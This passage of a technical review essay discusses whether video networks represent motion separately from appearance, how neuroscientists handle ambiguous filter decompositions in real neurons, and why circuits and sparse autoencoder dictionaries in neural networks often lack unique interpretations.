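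I3D, the network in Li and Li's main experiments, had about the same dynamic score as C2D, which filters each frame separately. Kowal and colleagues conclude that networks like I3D don't capture complex dynamics well. But C2D's filters can't detect motion, so its dynamic score must come from something else that survives repainting, most likely shape. I3D's score could have the same source, or the measure may be too crude to detect what I3D adds. The extended version of the study, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), acknowledges that shape can't be fully separated from either factor.

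The scores for whole layers are also easy to misread as shares of the channels. SlowFast's slow branch, trained alone on a large set of action clips, Kinetics-400, scores 21.4% dynamic and 38.4% static. The formula divides 100% among dynamic pairs, static pairs and pairs of identical videos, in proportion to e raised to each group's average correlation. Even a layer with no correlation in dynamic or static pairs would score 21.2% for each. Inverting the formula gives the slow branch average correlations of about 0.37 for dynamic pairs and 0.95 for static pairs.

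The training data also matter. Something-Something-v2 has categories that differ mainly in movement, such as moving an object from left to right or from right to left. The fast branch, trained alone on this dataset, scored 31.6% dynamic and 21.9% static (28.5% and 23.0% in the extended version). Networks trained on Diving48, a set of competitive dives meant to require motion, were hardly more dynamic than those trained on Kinetics-400, and they lost relatively little accuracy when trained and tested on shuffled frames. A high score on Diving48 is therefore weak evidence that a network represents motion, although *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses it as one of its three tests of motion understanding.

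In the extended study, Kowal and colleagues also tested whether the labels matter to the network's output. Removing 70% of SlowFast's dynamic units lowered accuracy on Something-Something-v2 by 5% more than removing as many static units. They then trained a 3D convolutional network while frequently switching off its most static units. Of the units that were either static or dynamic, 80.0% were dynamic, compared with 18.2% when units were switched off at random, as is usual. Accuracy barely changed, from 54.55% with random switching-off to 54.01%. The same architecture can therefore do a task about equally well with very different mixtures of units, so an analyst can't infer from a network's task how it separates appearance from motion.

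### Training a network to ignore the background

The networks in these measurements are several years old, and later work has tried to reduce their reliance on static content. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) trained a video transformer alongside a second stream that could use only static information. In one version, the second stream received shuffled frames or copies of a single frame. A penalty pushed the two streams' features toward statistical independence, and some versions also discouraged the main stream from representing the scene.

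Testing the network on clips with the people removed showed how much it relied on the background. On 32 action categories that people find hard to recognise from shuffled frames, the original network kept 77.0% of its accuracy without people in view. The most successful version reduced this to 66.5%, but its accuracy on the full clips also fell, from 80.9% to 73.9%. This trade-off isn't inevitable, because on 13 categories from another dataset, one version relied less on the background and was also more accurate, at 83.8% instead of 80.1%.

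On the 32 categories, the version with the most independent streams kept 73.5% of its accuracy on videos without people. Another version kept only 66.5%, which means it relied less on the background, yet its streams had more than twice as much statistical dependence. Making two sets of features independent therefore does not necessarily put appearance in one and motion in the other. The theorems on nonlinear factor models would also lead us to expect this.

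### Motion without appearance

If a network represents motion separately, its motion signals should persist when the appearance changes completely. Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) tested this in *Better, But Not Sufficient* by comparing networks with the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a brain region involved in recognising objects. They recorded from 131 sites in two monkeys watching 300-millisecond natural videos. Networks trained on video predicted the later part of the neural responses slightly better than networks trained on still images.

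Dunnhofer and colleagues then trained *decoders*, small models that estimate a quantity from activations or neural responses, to identify the direction in which an object moved, using only natural videos. For the test, they replaced the appearance of each video with random pixel values that moved as the original object had. A single frame of such a video looks like static, so the object is visible only through its motion.

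Decoders that used the neural responses remained accurate, while those that used the networks' activations fell to chance. The networks' representation of "left" for a natural object evidently doesn't carry over to moving noise, though their activations may still contain the direction in another form that a decoder trained on noise could find. For these networks, a claim about preferred direction may hold only for the kind of texture the analyst used to establish it.

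In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) ran a similar test on people and networks. Both learned five actions, such as push-ups and lunges, from ordinary clips, then had to recognise them in moving noise and in clips of sparse moving dots. The dot clips also had short-lived background dots, which make the outline of the moving body harder to see. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

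| | Ordinary clips | Moving noise | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| MViTv2 (transformer) | 100.0% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| I3D (3D convolutions) | 94.7% | 33.7% | 23.0% |
| DINOv3 (image features, averaged over frames) | 80.7% | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| Kumar and Giese's two-stream network | 94.8% | 68.4% | 64.3% |
| Its image stream alone | 95.5% | 24.9% | 19.7% |
| Its flow stream alone | 76.9% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

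Image features averaged over frames correctly identify four out of five of the ordinary clips, so recognizing them hardly requires motion. A network can do well on such clips without learning a motion code that works for any texture. Unfamiliarity with noise probably explains part of the failure, but not all of it. Kumar and Giese cite a 2022 study by Ilic, Pock and Wildes in which networks had difficulty even after training on appearance-free videos.

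The two streams alone show a clear division of labour, as one would expect from their inputs. But the comparison favours the flow stream, because the experimenters made the test clips by moving noise and dots according to optical flow. The flow stream starts by estimating that flow, so it recovers roughly what they put in. The network also weakens any movement that differs from its surroundings. Without this step, accuracy on the dots falls from 64.3% to 33.5%. The step is a smoothness prior, and it works well here because the misleading dots in the background move incoherently.

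### Speed and direction in current video models

Newer networks learn from video without action labels, often by predicting hidden parts of a clip. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied two such families of transformers, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They rendered 392 videos of a rolling ball, using seven starting positions for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. They trained linear *probes*, which estimate speed or direction as a weighted sum of a layer's activations.

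Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network. Because the ball always looks the same, a faster ball changes more pixels from frame to frame. A probe could therefore estimate speed from the amount of change without any representation of movement, since flicker would change pixels too. This explanation works less well for direction, because a ball rolling left and one rolling right can change the same number of pixels.

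The responses of single units at this depth vary smoothly with direction and peak at one angle, and the units' preferred angles cover the full circle. Direction signals are tied to particular places in the frame before this depth, but after it a probe trained on one half of the frame also works on the other. The code for direction is therefore largely independent of position, but the experiment can't show whether it is also independent of appearance, because the ball always looks the same. In a dataset with objects of various shapes, colours and materials, direction emerged at a similar depth, though the probes were far less accurate.

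In the layers of V-JEPA 2 where direction emerges, Joseph and colleagues also stopped blocks from exchanging information with others up to three blocks away in space and one step away in time. The probe's R², the share of the variation in direction that it explains, fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy at classifying still photographs fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. This is good evidence that direction depends on a local comparison across space and time that static recognition largely doesn't need.

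A second intervention changed the direction signal itself. Moving the activations along the weights of one to five probes left an average error of more than 50 degrees from the target angle. Using 20 probes reduced the error to 11.9 degrees, from 82.9 degrees before the change. A separate probe, trained on other videos, measured these errors, so the effect isn't specific to the probes that produced it. The experiment shows that the direction code is spread over dozens of dimensions, but the probe's readings don't show whether the network would go on to predict a ball moving in the new direction.

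Probes can also succeed without using motion. In the test videos of *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), a probe on V-JEPA identified the direction of motion 98.8% of the time. A probe on SigLIP, a network trained on still images, reached 97.4%, because the object's starting position was enough to predict the direction. The gap was much larger for telling whether a clip ran forwards or backwards, with 80.8% for V-JEPA and 65.3% for SigLIP. Joseph and colleagues prevented probes from relying on starting position by choosing it in the same way for every direction.

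Other networks can't represent velocity at all. Some *world models*, which predict what will happen next in an environment, encode each frame separately and learn to predict the next frame's code. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frozen in a Frame* that two scenes with objects in the same positions but moving in opposite directions look identical in a single sharp frame, so they have the same code whatever the network's size or training. On four benchmarks, linear probes recovered positions from a published model's codes with an R² of about 0.95, but recovered velocities no better than chance.

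The argument depends on frames having no motion blur, since streaks in a still image can be evidence of movement. Bladon and Bent note that photographs that imply motion activate the motion region MT in the human brain.

Zhang and colleagues propose a network with two codes, one for the configuration of the scene in a single frame and another for motion. The network calculates the motion code from differences between successive configuration codes, in a way that always gives exactly zero for a frozen video. In a task that required stopping at a target, this design reduced the final distance from the target by 55% for a simulated pendulum. Because the motion code is part of the network's computation, researchers can study it separately. However, it is not a displacement field, and the configuration code contains positions as well as whatever else the frame shows.

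### Motion in video generators

Networks that generate video allow a stronger test, because an intervention can change the video they produce. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, studied Wan2.1, which generates videos from text. They blanked the network's representation of a verb such as "kick" wherever the network used the prompt. This weakened the action for five of six verbs, according to scores from a separate network. The experiment tests how the instruction enters the network, but because blanking the verb is nearly the same as deleting it from the prompt, the result reveals little about how the network represents the movement afterwards.

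They also removed the signal that marks each block's position in time. The videos became almost still, and even the camera stopped moving. All movement evidently depends on this signal, but so would flicker or any other change over time, so the result doesn't show that the network stores motion separately.

Attention in these generators consists of many *heads*, each controlling one pattern of exchange between blocks. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) finds that some heads follow objects from frame to frame while others preserve the structure within a frame, which looks like a learned division between motion and appearance. However, *Training-free steering of video diffusion models for functional object interaction* (2026) reports that some heads with high motion scores point in the same direction in every scene, reflecting a fixed bias towards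 certain positions regardless of what is moving. The method discards these heads by checking how well their directions agree across scenes. The same check would be just as useful for displacement fields fitted to preferred videos.

### Which units could support separate claims?

Separating appearance from motion is safest for units in a two-stream network that come before the streams meet. Only images or only optical flow can affect such a unit, so one can describe its preference in that input without mentioning the other. Claims about velocity are similarly safe for an explicit motion code like the one Zhang and colleagues built. The separation is less certain for units in SlowFast's fast branch. Many of them tolerate a change of texture, but they receive ordinary frames and may respond to shape or flicker.

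An ordinary 3D convolutional network can also contain units that strongly prefer particular directions of motion. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization*, trained one on unlabelled videos, with an extra loss term that encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike. In one layer, about 72% of the units were clearly direction-selective for drifting gratings, compared with about 80% of neurons in the macaque's motion area. These units are good candidates for a claim about motion, but a grating is only one kind of texture, so the claim would need to be tested with other textures moving in the same directions.

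There is less reason to think that the kernels Li and Li visualised in I3D and C3D separate appearance from motion. Neither architecture divides the two, and the results for I3D suggest that much of what it learns about actions depends on appearance. Individual kernels may still separate them, especially in early layers. To show that a kernel does, an analyst would have to vary texture and movement independently and measure its activation, because a displacement field fitted to one preferred video gives no information about other textures.

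Transformers like V-JEPA 2 represent the direction of motion across so many dimensions that no single unit contains it. One unit's preferred video would show at most that unit's contribution, so a claim about how the network represents motion has to concern the whole group of units.

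## How have neuroscientists dealt with the same ambiguity in real neurons?

Neuroscientists usually can't see how a neuron weights its inputs, so they infer which patterns it combines from its responses to pictures or videos. They have long known that different sets of patterns can explain the same responses equally well. Some methods identify only what all these sets have in common. Others choose one set by comparing its predictions with further responses, which gives better evidence for the choice than a smoothness penalty does.

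### Detecting motion without matching frames

Many early models of motion perception resemble the warp model. In these models, the visual system finds a feature in one frame, looks for it in the next, and divides the distance it moved by the time between frames. In *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, Adelson and Bergen (1985) argued that this matching is often unnecessary. People see complex motion even in a sequence of random stripe patterns, where it is unclear which stripe in one frame matches which stripe in the next.

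Their *motion energy model* treats time as another dimension. If we plot position from left to right and time from top to bottom, a moving bar becomes a slanted strip, and the slant depends on the bar's velocity. A filter, here a set of weights for different positions and times, responds to this motion if its weights have the same slant. But as a grating drifts past, the output of one such filter keeps changing sign, because the bright stripes fall first on positive weights and then on negative ones. The model therefore uses two filters with the same slant, a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds the squares of their outputs a and b:

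E = a² + b²

For a steadily drifting grating, a and b are cos ωt and sin ωt, so E is always 1.

The response doesn't determine the two filters, for the same reason that test scores don't determine two Gaussian factors. Rotating the pair by any angle, with cosine c and sine s, gives two new filters whose outputs are ca + sb and cb − sa. The squares of these outputs also add up to a² + b², because c² + s² = 1. For example, a rotation of about 53 degrees turns the outputs 3 and 4 into 5 and 0, and E is 25 in both cases. Each rotated pair consists of the same slanted stripes in slightly different positions, and there is no reason to treat one pair as the real one.

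The unit's preferred video isn't unique either. Activation maximisation would produce drifting stripes whose positions depend on the starting noise. The unit contains no template and never calculates a displacement, although the warp model could describe these stripes as a template in steady motion and get the direction right. The unit doesn't measure speed on its own, since a weak response can mean that the grating is faint or moving at the wrong speed. Adelson and Bergen suggest estimating velocity by comparing several units with different preferences.

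However, we can tell from the unit's responses, but not from the pixels of a grating, whether "movement" or "flicker" better describes what excites it. A flickering grating is the sum of two half-contrast gratings drifting in opposite directions. An ideal unit for rightward motion responds only to the one drifting right, so its response to flicker is a quarter of its response to a full-contrast grating drifting right. In the last stage of Adelson and Bergen's model, another unit subtracts the leftward response from the rightward one, so its output for flicker is exactly zero.

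Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, extended the argument about rotation to every unit whose response is a quadratic function of the pixel values. They write the response as a sum of squared exciting filters, minus a sum of squared inhibiting filters, plus a linear term and a constant. Rotating the filters within either group does not change the response to any input. Berkes and Wiskott rotated the filters of a unit they had trained on moving pictures. The strongest original filters were clean striped patches, and the rotated ones were messier, though the direction and width of the stripes were still recognisable.

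We can choose a set by requiring the filters to be at right angles to each other, as the usual mathematical analysis does. For this unit, the two strongest exciting filters then had strengths of 6.56 and 6.54, so rotating them would hardly matter even under that requirement. A tidy appearance is also an unreliable guide, since Berkes and Wiskott show a pattern that looks meaningless on its own but bends the stripes when added to the unit's preferred image.

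Models with different inner workings can also produce the same output. The Reichardt model detects motion by multiplying the signal from one place by a delayed signal from a neighbouring place. Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992) note that it can have the same final output as an energy model with the subtraction stage. But no stage of the Reichardt model matches the energy unit before the subtraction. Recordings from cells in the visual cortex of cats that may correspond to this unit can therefore help decide between the models.

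### Recovering a space of filters

*Spike-triggered covariance* is a way to estimate a neuron's filters from its responses. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues describe it in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*. The experimenter shows the neuron random clips and collects those that came just before a spike, the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals. For an energy unit, the average of these clips is blank, because a clip and its negative are equally likely to cause a spike. But the clips contain unusually large amounts, positive or negative, of the patterns that excite the unit, so their variance along these patterns is higher than the variance among all the clips shown. The variance is lower along patterns that suppress the neuron.

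In a simulation with 50,000 clips of 48 values each, an energy unit produced 4,298 spikes, and two patterns clearly stood out. They span the same *subspace* as the unit's real filters, meaning that each real filter is a weighted sum of the two patterns and vice versa. The method can recover only this subspace. It doesn't assume any particular rule for combining the filters, so the ambiguity goes beyond rotation. For example, any response that is a function of a and b is also a function of a + b and a − b.

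The recovered patterns can be misleading if taken literally. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron with four filters, each tuned to stripes at a different angle. The average clip before a spike was a round spot with a surround of opposite sign, which suggests that the neuron is not tuned to angle. This average lies in the correct subspace, but it doesn't look like any of the neuron's filters.

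The choice of clips matters too, because the method is guaranteed to work only if the pixel values follow Gaussian distributions. When Schwartz and colleagues used clips with only two brightness levels, a simulated neuron with two suppressing filters appeared to have four.

*Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (Rust, Schwartz and colleagues, 2005) applied spike-triggered covariance to neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. The analysis found too many filters to map how a neuron responded to every combination of filter outputs, so the researchers summed the squared outputs of the excitatory filters and, separately, those of the suppressive filters. The responses supported this rule, since inputs that excited a neuron equally lay on ellipses in the subspace spanned by the filters. But with any rule based on sums of squares, the filters can be rotated within that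 subspace without changing the result.

### Choosing axes by how the neuron responds

If a neuron combines filter outputs in some way other than summing their squares, its responses can show which axes are right. Suppose one input gives the filter outputs (5, 0) and another gives (3.54, 3.54). The squares add up to 25 in both cases, so an energy unit responds equally. A neuron that fires if either output exceeds 4 responds only to the first input. An analyst who turned the axes by 45 degrees but kept the same rule would calculate (3.54, −3.54) for the first input and (5, 0) for the second, and would predict a response only to the second. The experiment would therefore rule out the rotated axes.

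Independent component analysis also rules out rotations, but its evidence comes from the statistics of the data, while here it comes from the neuron.

Kaardal, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Functional Bases for Multidimensional Neural Computations*, turned this idea into a method. They first use spike-triggered covariance to find the subspace, then look within it for the features that best predict the spikes under a logical rule. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be numbers between 0 and 1 that rise with the amount of each feature in the input. The probability of a spike is then

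1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂) … (1 − gₙ)

if any one feature is enough (OR), and g₁g₂ … gₙ if the neuron needs all of them (AND). The features don't have to be at right angles.

They tested the method on a simulated neuron that fires when a spot with a surround appears in any of four corners. Fitting the OR rule recovered the four spots, and its predictions correlated with the neuron's true spike probability at 0.97. The AND rule gave four almost identical features and a correlation of 0.77. One can therefore detect the wrong rule, and so the wrong parts, by its worse predictions. Adding a fifth feature to the OR rule didn't improve the fit, which showed that four was the right number.

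Of 53 neurons from salamander retinas, 30 had more than one feature, and the OR rule fitted 28 of these better than the AND rule did. For one neuron, spike-triggered covariance gave four patterns, three of which had regions of opposite sign, while the OR rule gave four compact, neighbouring spots. Kaardal and colleagues suggest the spots could be inputs from bipolar cells, which carry signals from the light receptors towards the recorded neurons. This is plausible, though they would have expected about ten such inputs.

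The evidence for these particular spots is weaker than the count of 28 suggests. For the neuron with four spots, the log-likelihoods of the two rules, which measure how well they predict unseen responses, differed by only about half a per cent. Kaardal and colleagues also compared only two logical rules, and a third might fit better and give different features. They acknowledge that no choice of axes is better than another for an ideal energy unit. Real neurons may differ from the ideal enough to make one choice better.

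In *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017) instead require that the parts contain no negative values, which suits neurons that add up the signals of many similar inputs. As with the logical rules, this gives real parts only if the restriction is true of the neuron.

### Testing whether space and time separate

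Kaardal and colleagues simplified the retinal data by assuming one time course for all the features of a neuron. This is exact only if the neuron's filters are *space-time separable*, meaning that each filter's weights are a spatial pattern multiplied by a time course. One can test this by writing a filter's weights as a table and applying singular value decomposition, the method that Höfling and colleagues used to simplify their preferred videos. The following filter covers two positions and two frames:

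| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier frame | 3 | 1 |
| Later frame | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying this table by its transpose (the table with its rows and columns exchanged) gives the rows 10, 6 and 6, 10. The eigenvalues of the product are 16 and 4, and their square roots, 4 and 2, are the table's *singular values*. A separable filter has only one nonzero singular value. For example, the filter with rows 2, 4 and 1, 2 is separable because its first row is twice its second, and its only nonzero singular value is 5. The filter in the table has two, so it isn't separable, but it is the sum of two separable parts, one with the rows 2, 2 and 2, 2 and the other with the rows 1, −1 and −1, 1.

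The first part accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of the squared weights, but it completely loses the filter's preference for direction. The full filter's output is 3 + 3 = 6 for a spot that moves from left to right and 1 + 1 = 2 for one that moves from right to left, while the first part alone gives 4 in both cases. A single separable filter can never be direction-selective, as Adelson and Bergen note, so networks with factorised convolutions have to combine at least two to detect direction. A high percentage is therefore not enough to justify keeping only one part when the question concerns motion.

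A filter has a fixed number of separable parts, but more than one set of parts can produce it. The same table can also be written as the pattern 3, 1 in the earlier frame followed by the pattern 1, 3 in the later one. Singular value decomposition gives the other pair because it requires both the patterns and the time courses to be at right angles. In an ideal energy unit, every rotated filter still needs two patterns, so the claim that its filters are inseparable doesn't depend on which pair the analyst uses.

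### Checking a split on living neurons

Ding and colleagues directly tested a split in their mouse experiments. Each neuron's 20 exciting images had a fixed region and a variable region. To set a precise boundary between them, they tried variable regions of several sizes, optimised a texture for each, and chose the size that best balanced a strong predicted response with varied images. In the fixed region, they kept the content of the neuron's single best image.

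If the split is right, any crop from the texture should work as long as the fixed part stays the same. To test this, Ding and colleagues combined the fixed part with different crops and showed the new images to the mice. The neurons responded 86% as strongly as they did to the 20 original images, but only 31% as strongly when a texture filled the whole area. The fixed part gave the split images an advantage because it came directly from the best image, but the result also held without the neurons whose fixed part made up most of the image.

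They also changed one part at a time:

| Change | Remaining response |
|---|---|
| Removing the fixed part from the best image | 74% |
| Removing the variable part from the best image | 33% |
| Replacing the fixed part of the split images with random natural patches | 55% |
| Replacing the texture of the split images with another neuron's texture | 74% |

Both parts affect the neuron's response, but not equally. The neuron still gives most of its response without the fixed part, so it does not simply require that pattern. It also gives most of its response when the variable region has the wrong texture, which suggests that its preference for a particular texture is moderate.

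Ding and colleagues made two further comparisons to test whether the split is arbitrary. First, they tried dividing the images into two variable regions, and combining a fixed pattern and a texture without separating them in space. Both alternatives resembled the original exciting images less and drove weaker responses. Second, they made images that differed from the best image in random ways but were closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the 20 exciting ones. These produced only 55% of the response to the exciting images, so the neurons evidently tolerate specific kinds of change rather than any small change.

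These tests don't prove that the split is unique, since an image can be divided in many other ways. The exact border also depends on how one balances response against variety. Nor do the neurons fall into clear classes. An index of how much of the area can vary had a median of 0.53 for simulated neurons that need one exact pattern, 0.65 for real neurons and 0.87 for simulated energy units. Still, the tests support the split much more strongly than a good reconstruction would, because they checked its predictions on new images, to which the neurons could have failed to respond.

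### Appearance and motion in predicted brain regions

The videos that Tang and colleagues optimised with NEvo separate appearance from motion more explicitly, but no one has yet tested them on a brain. The researchers fitted a model based on V-JEPA 2 to brain recordings of people watching videos, and it predicts how each region will respond. NEvo searches over text prompts for image and video generators. In the image stage, prompts list choices about appearance, such as subject, texture and lighting, and in the video stage they list choices about motion, such as rhythm, camera movement and type of event. From each set of 20 prompts, the search keeps the best 30%, exchanges parts between them and changes some choices at random.

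The experimenters therefore decide in advance which choices count as appearance and which as motion. Their main check compares each video with a version frozen at its first frame. Freezing lowered the predicted response by 0.61 ± 0.05 in MT and by 0.14 ± 0.02 in the face region, FFA. The larger drop in MT is expected if the second stage adds mainly motion there. However, freezing a video also removes anything that appears after the first frame. If a face turns towards the camera halfway through, the frozen version loses the front view as well as the movement.

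Another experiment by Tang and colleagues shows that this can happen. They fixed the first frame to a picture of two stacked plasticine discs and optimised only the motion. For MT, the discs mostly slid and oscillated. For a region that responds to social interaction, the videos developed features like faces, although the search could choose only among descriptions of motion. The generator had added new appearance during the stage meant for movement. Freezing the video at each frame in turn, and comparing the full video with the still that produces the strongest response, would show how much of the 0.14 in FFA comes from movement.

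Even then, the result would be about the model. Tang and colleagues say that the videos may reflect the model's biases as well as the brain's preferences, and that brain imaging experiments are needed to check. They also average the predicted response over a whole region, so motion could have a separate effect on the region without having one on any single neuron.

### What carries over to artificial networks

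Some of this work is easier in an artificial network, because the weights are known. Each first-layer kernel in C3D has 27 weights in each of three frames, so one can write it as a three-row table and calculate its singular values without needing a preferred video. If only one singular value is clearly above zero, the kernel is nearly separable and can't distinguish opposite directions of motion. This works only for the first layer, because the activations of deeper units are not weighted sums of pixel values.

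Analysts may also be less free to rotate filters than in the energy model, since most networks replace negative sums with zero instead of squaring them. Suppose two filters output a and b, and a unit adds up the positive parts of a, −a, b and −b. Its activation is 7 when (a, b) is (3, 4) but 5 when it is (5, 0), although a² + b² is 25 in both cases. The axes therefore affect the response, and an analyst can try to identify them as Kaardal and colleagues did. This would show which patterns the unit combines, but those patterns might not correspond to a texture and its movements.

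Spike-triggered covariance is harder to apply to whole videos. Schwartz and colleagues report that Rust and colleagues typically needed at least 100 spikes for each value in the stimulus. At that rate, a preferred video like Li and Li's, with 786,432 values, would require about 79 million spikes. Testing an artificial unit should take fewer trials, because it returns an exact activation for every input, while a neuron spikes only occasionally. But random pixels may hardly excite a unit deep in the network.

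Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from inputs that already excite the unit. They needed a model to find those inputs and mice to check the model's predictions, whereas with an artificial network, the analyst can search for exciting videos and test recombined ones on the same unit. Their way of testing applies to other systems, but there is no reason to expect the division into a fixed region and a texture that they found in neurons in the mouse visual cortex.

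## Do other ways of taking networks apart give unique answers, and does it matter?

An analyst can read every weight of an artificial network and change any of its activations, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Even with this access, two widely used methods often don't settle which description of the network is right. In one, the analyst looks for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can do a task on its own. In the other, the analyst looks for a dictionary of simple patterns that add up to the network's activations.

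### A network small enough to check completely

The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied has only two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, so they could try every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. For each one, they removed the rest of the network and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits made no errors.

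They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 across all circuits. These counts exclude interpretations that differ only by trivial relabelling, such as swapping 0 and 1.

Another of their XOR networks shows why there are so many interpretations. One neuron in its first layer has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a medium one when exactly one input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. To treat this neuron as a logic gate, the analyst has to choose a threshold. The neuron computes "not both" with a threshold of about 0 and "neither" with a threshold of 0.32. Each choice leaves several options for the neurons in the next layer, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

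Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. To test a match, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only the two XOR algorithms that got perfect scores, and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network that passed every test.

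Many of these explanations differ only slightly. For example, a circuit can include a connection it doesn't need, or two interpretations may disagree about a single gate. But the two recipes reach the same output by different steps, so the tests do fail to single out one explanation.

When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

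Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of tasks rose to four, then didn't change significantly from four to six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease, because a network trained on more tasks may use a smaller part of itself for each one. Large networks have both more neurons and more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect is stronger in them. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

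### Circuits in language models

Researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons, though not every circuit in a language model. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for questions that require two steps. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

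Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, eight in another and seven in a third. Among the questions whose answer the full group changed, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 questions in the three models.

Such alternatives were more common when the correct answer had only a small lead. They existed for 13 of 15 such questions, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is tentative. It makes sense, though, because many groups of neurons can make the small change needed to overturn a small lead.

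*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task. The same idea applies to sums of whole numbers. Twenty numbers between 1 and 100 have 1,048,576 subsets, but each subset's sum must be between 0 and 2,000, so many subsets have the same sum. In a language model, the numbers correspond to each connection's contribution to the output. Different sets of connections can produce nearly the same output, and the small difference doesn't matter if the right answer scores clearly higher than the others. The proof doesn't establish how many such circuits a particular model has.

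Circuits that look different may still do the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, a model has to predict D. They searched for circuits in five language models, varying how common the symbols were in the training data. They repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits in total.

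The circuits for rare symbols were larger than those for common ones and contained different connections, but circuits found with one kind of symbol also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections found for most symbol frequencies alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of symbol also gave different circuits, so much of the variation comes from the search.

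Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their method was too crude to detect real differences. They trained small networks to follow two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct intervention that the rules relied on different components. The method detected the difference, which makes the result for copying much more convincing. That result also shows that non-uniqueness need not be as severe as in the XOR network, since the copying circuits mostly differ in connections that hardly matter.

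### What each sparse autoencoder assumes

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here x is the list of activations for one input, each d is a dictionary item (a list of the same length), and each z is the weight of an item. The weights form the *code* for the input, and most of them are zero. Researchers try to interpret each item as a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The dictionary usually has many more items than x has activations, so each input would have infinitely many exact codes without a limit on the number of nonzero weights.

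The design of the autoencoder restricts which concepts it can find, even though the analyst doesn't choose them in advance. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues work out these restrictions for three common designs. In two of them, ReLU and JumpReLU, an item becomes active if a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. It is therefore active on one side of a flat boundary, and can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from all the others.

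The third design, TopK, activates the k items with the largest weighted sums. This works best if concepts differ in direction and not just in strength. It also assumes that every concept needs the same number of items, however complex it is.

Suppose three concepts correspond to the values 1, 2 and 3 along the same line. No single threshold separates the middle concept from the other two, and TopK can't distinguish them by direction either. An item that measures how close the activation is to 2 would separate the middle concept from the others.

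Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. Their score equals 1 if an item is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 for a cluster that it couldn't. In another test, each concept varied in 6 to 126 independent ways. TopK explained at least 80% of a concept's variation only if k exceeded the number of ways that concept varied.

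Hindupur and colleagues' own design, SpaDE, compares activations with learned reference points. It scored 1 for both clusters in the first test. The comparison favours SpaDE because they designed it for the kinds of concept in the tests, but it also isolated classes of photographs better in activations from a real vision network. They acknowledge that SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates the concepts. It can also split a single concept into several. Choosing an autoencoder is similar to choosing between the warp model and the separable model, because each autoencoder or model can describe some structures easily and others badly or not at all.

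### Good scores with the wrong parts

No one knows the correct dictionary for a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time. They then trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active items.

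When some planted features were much more frequent than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

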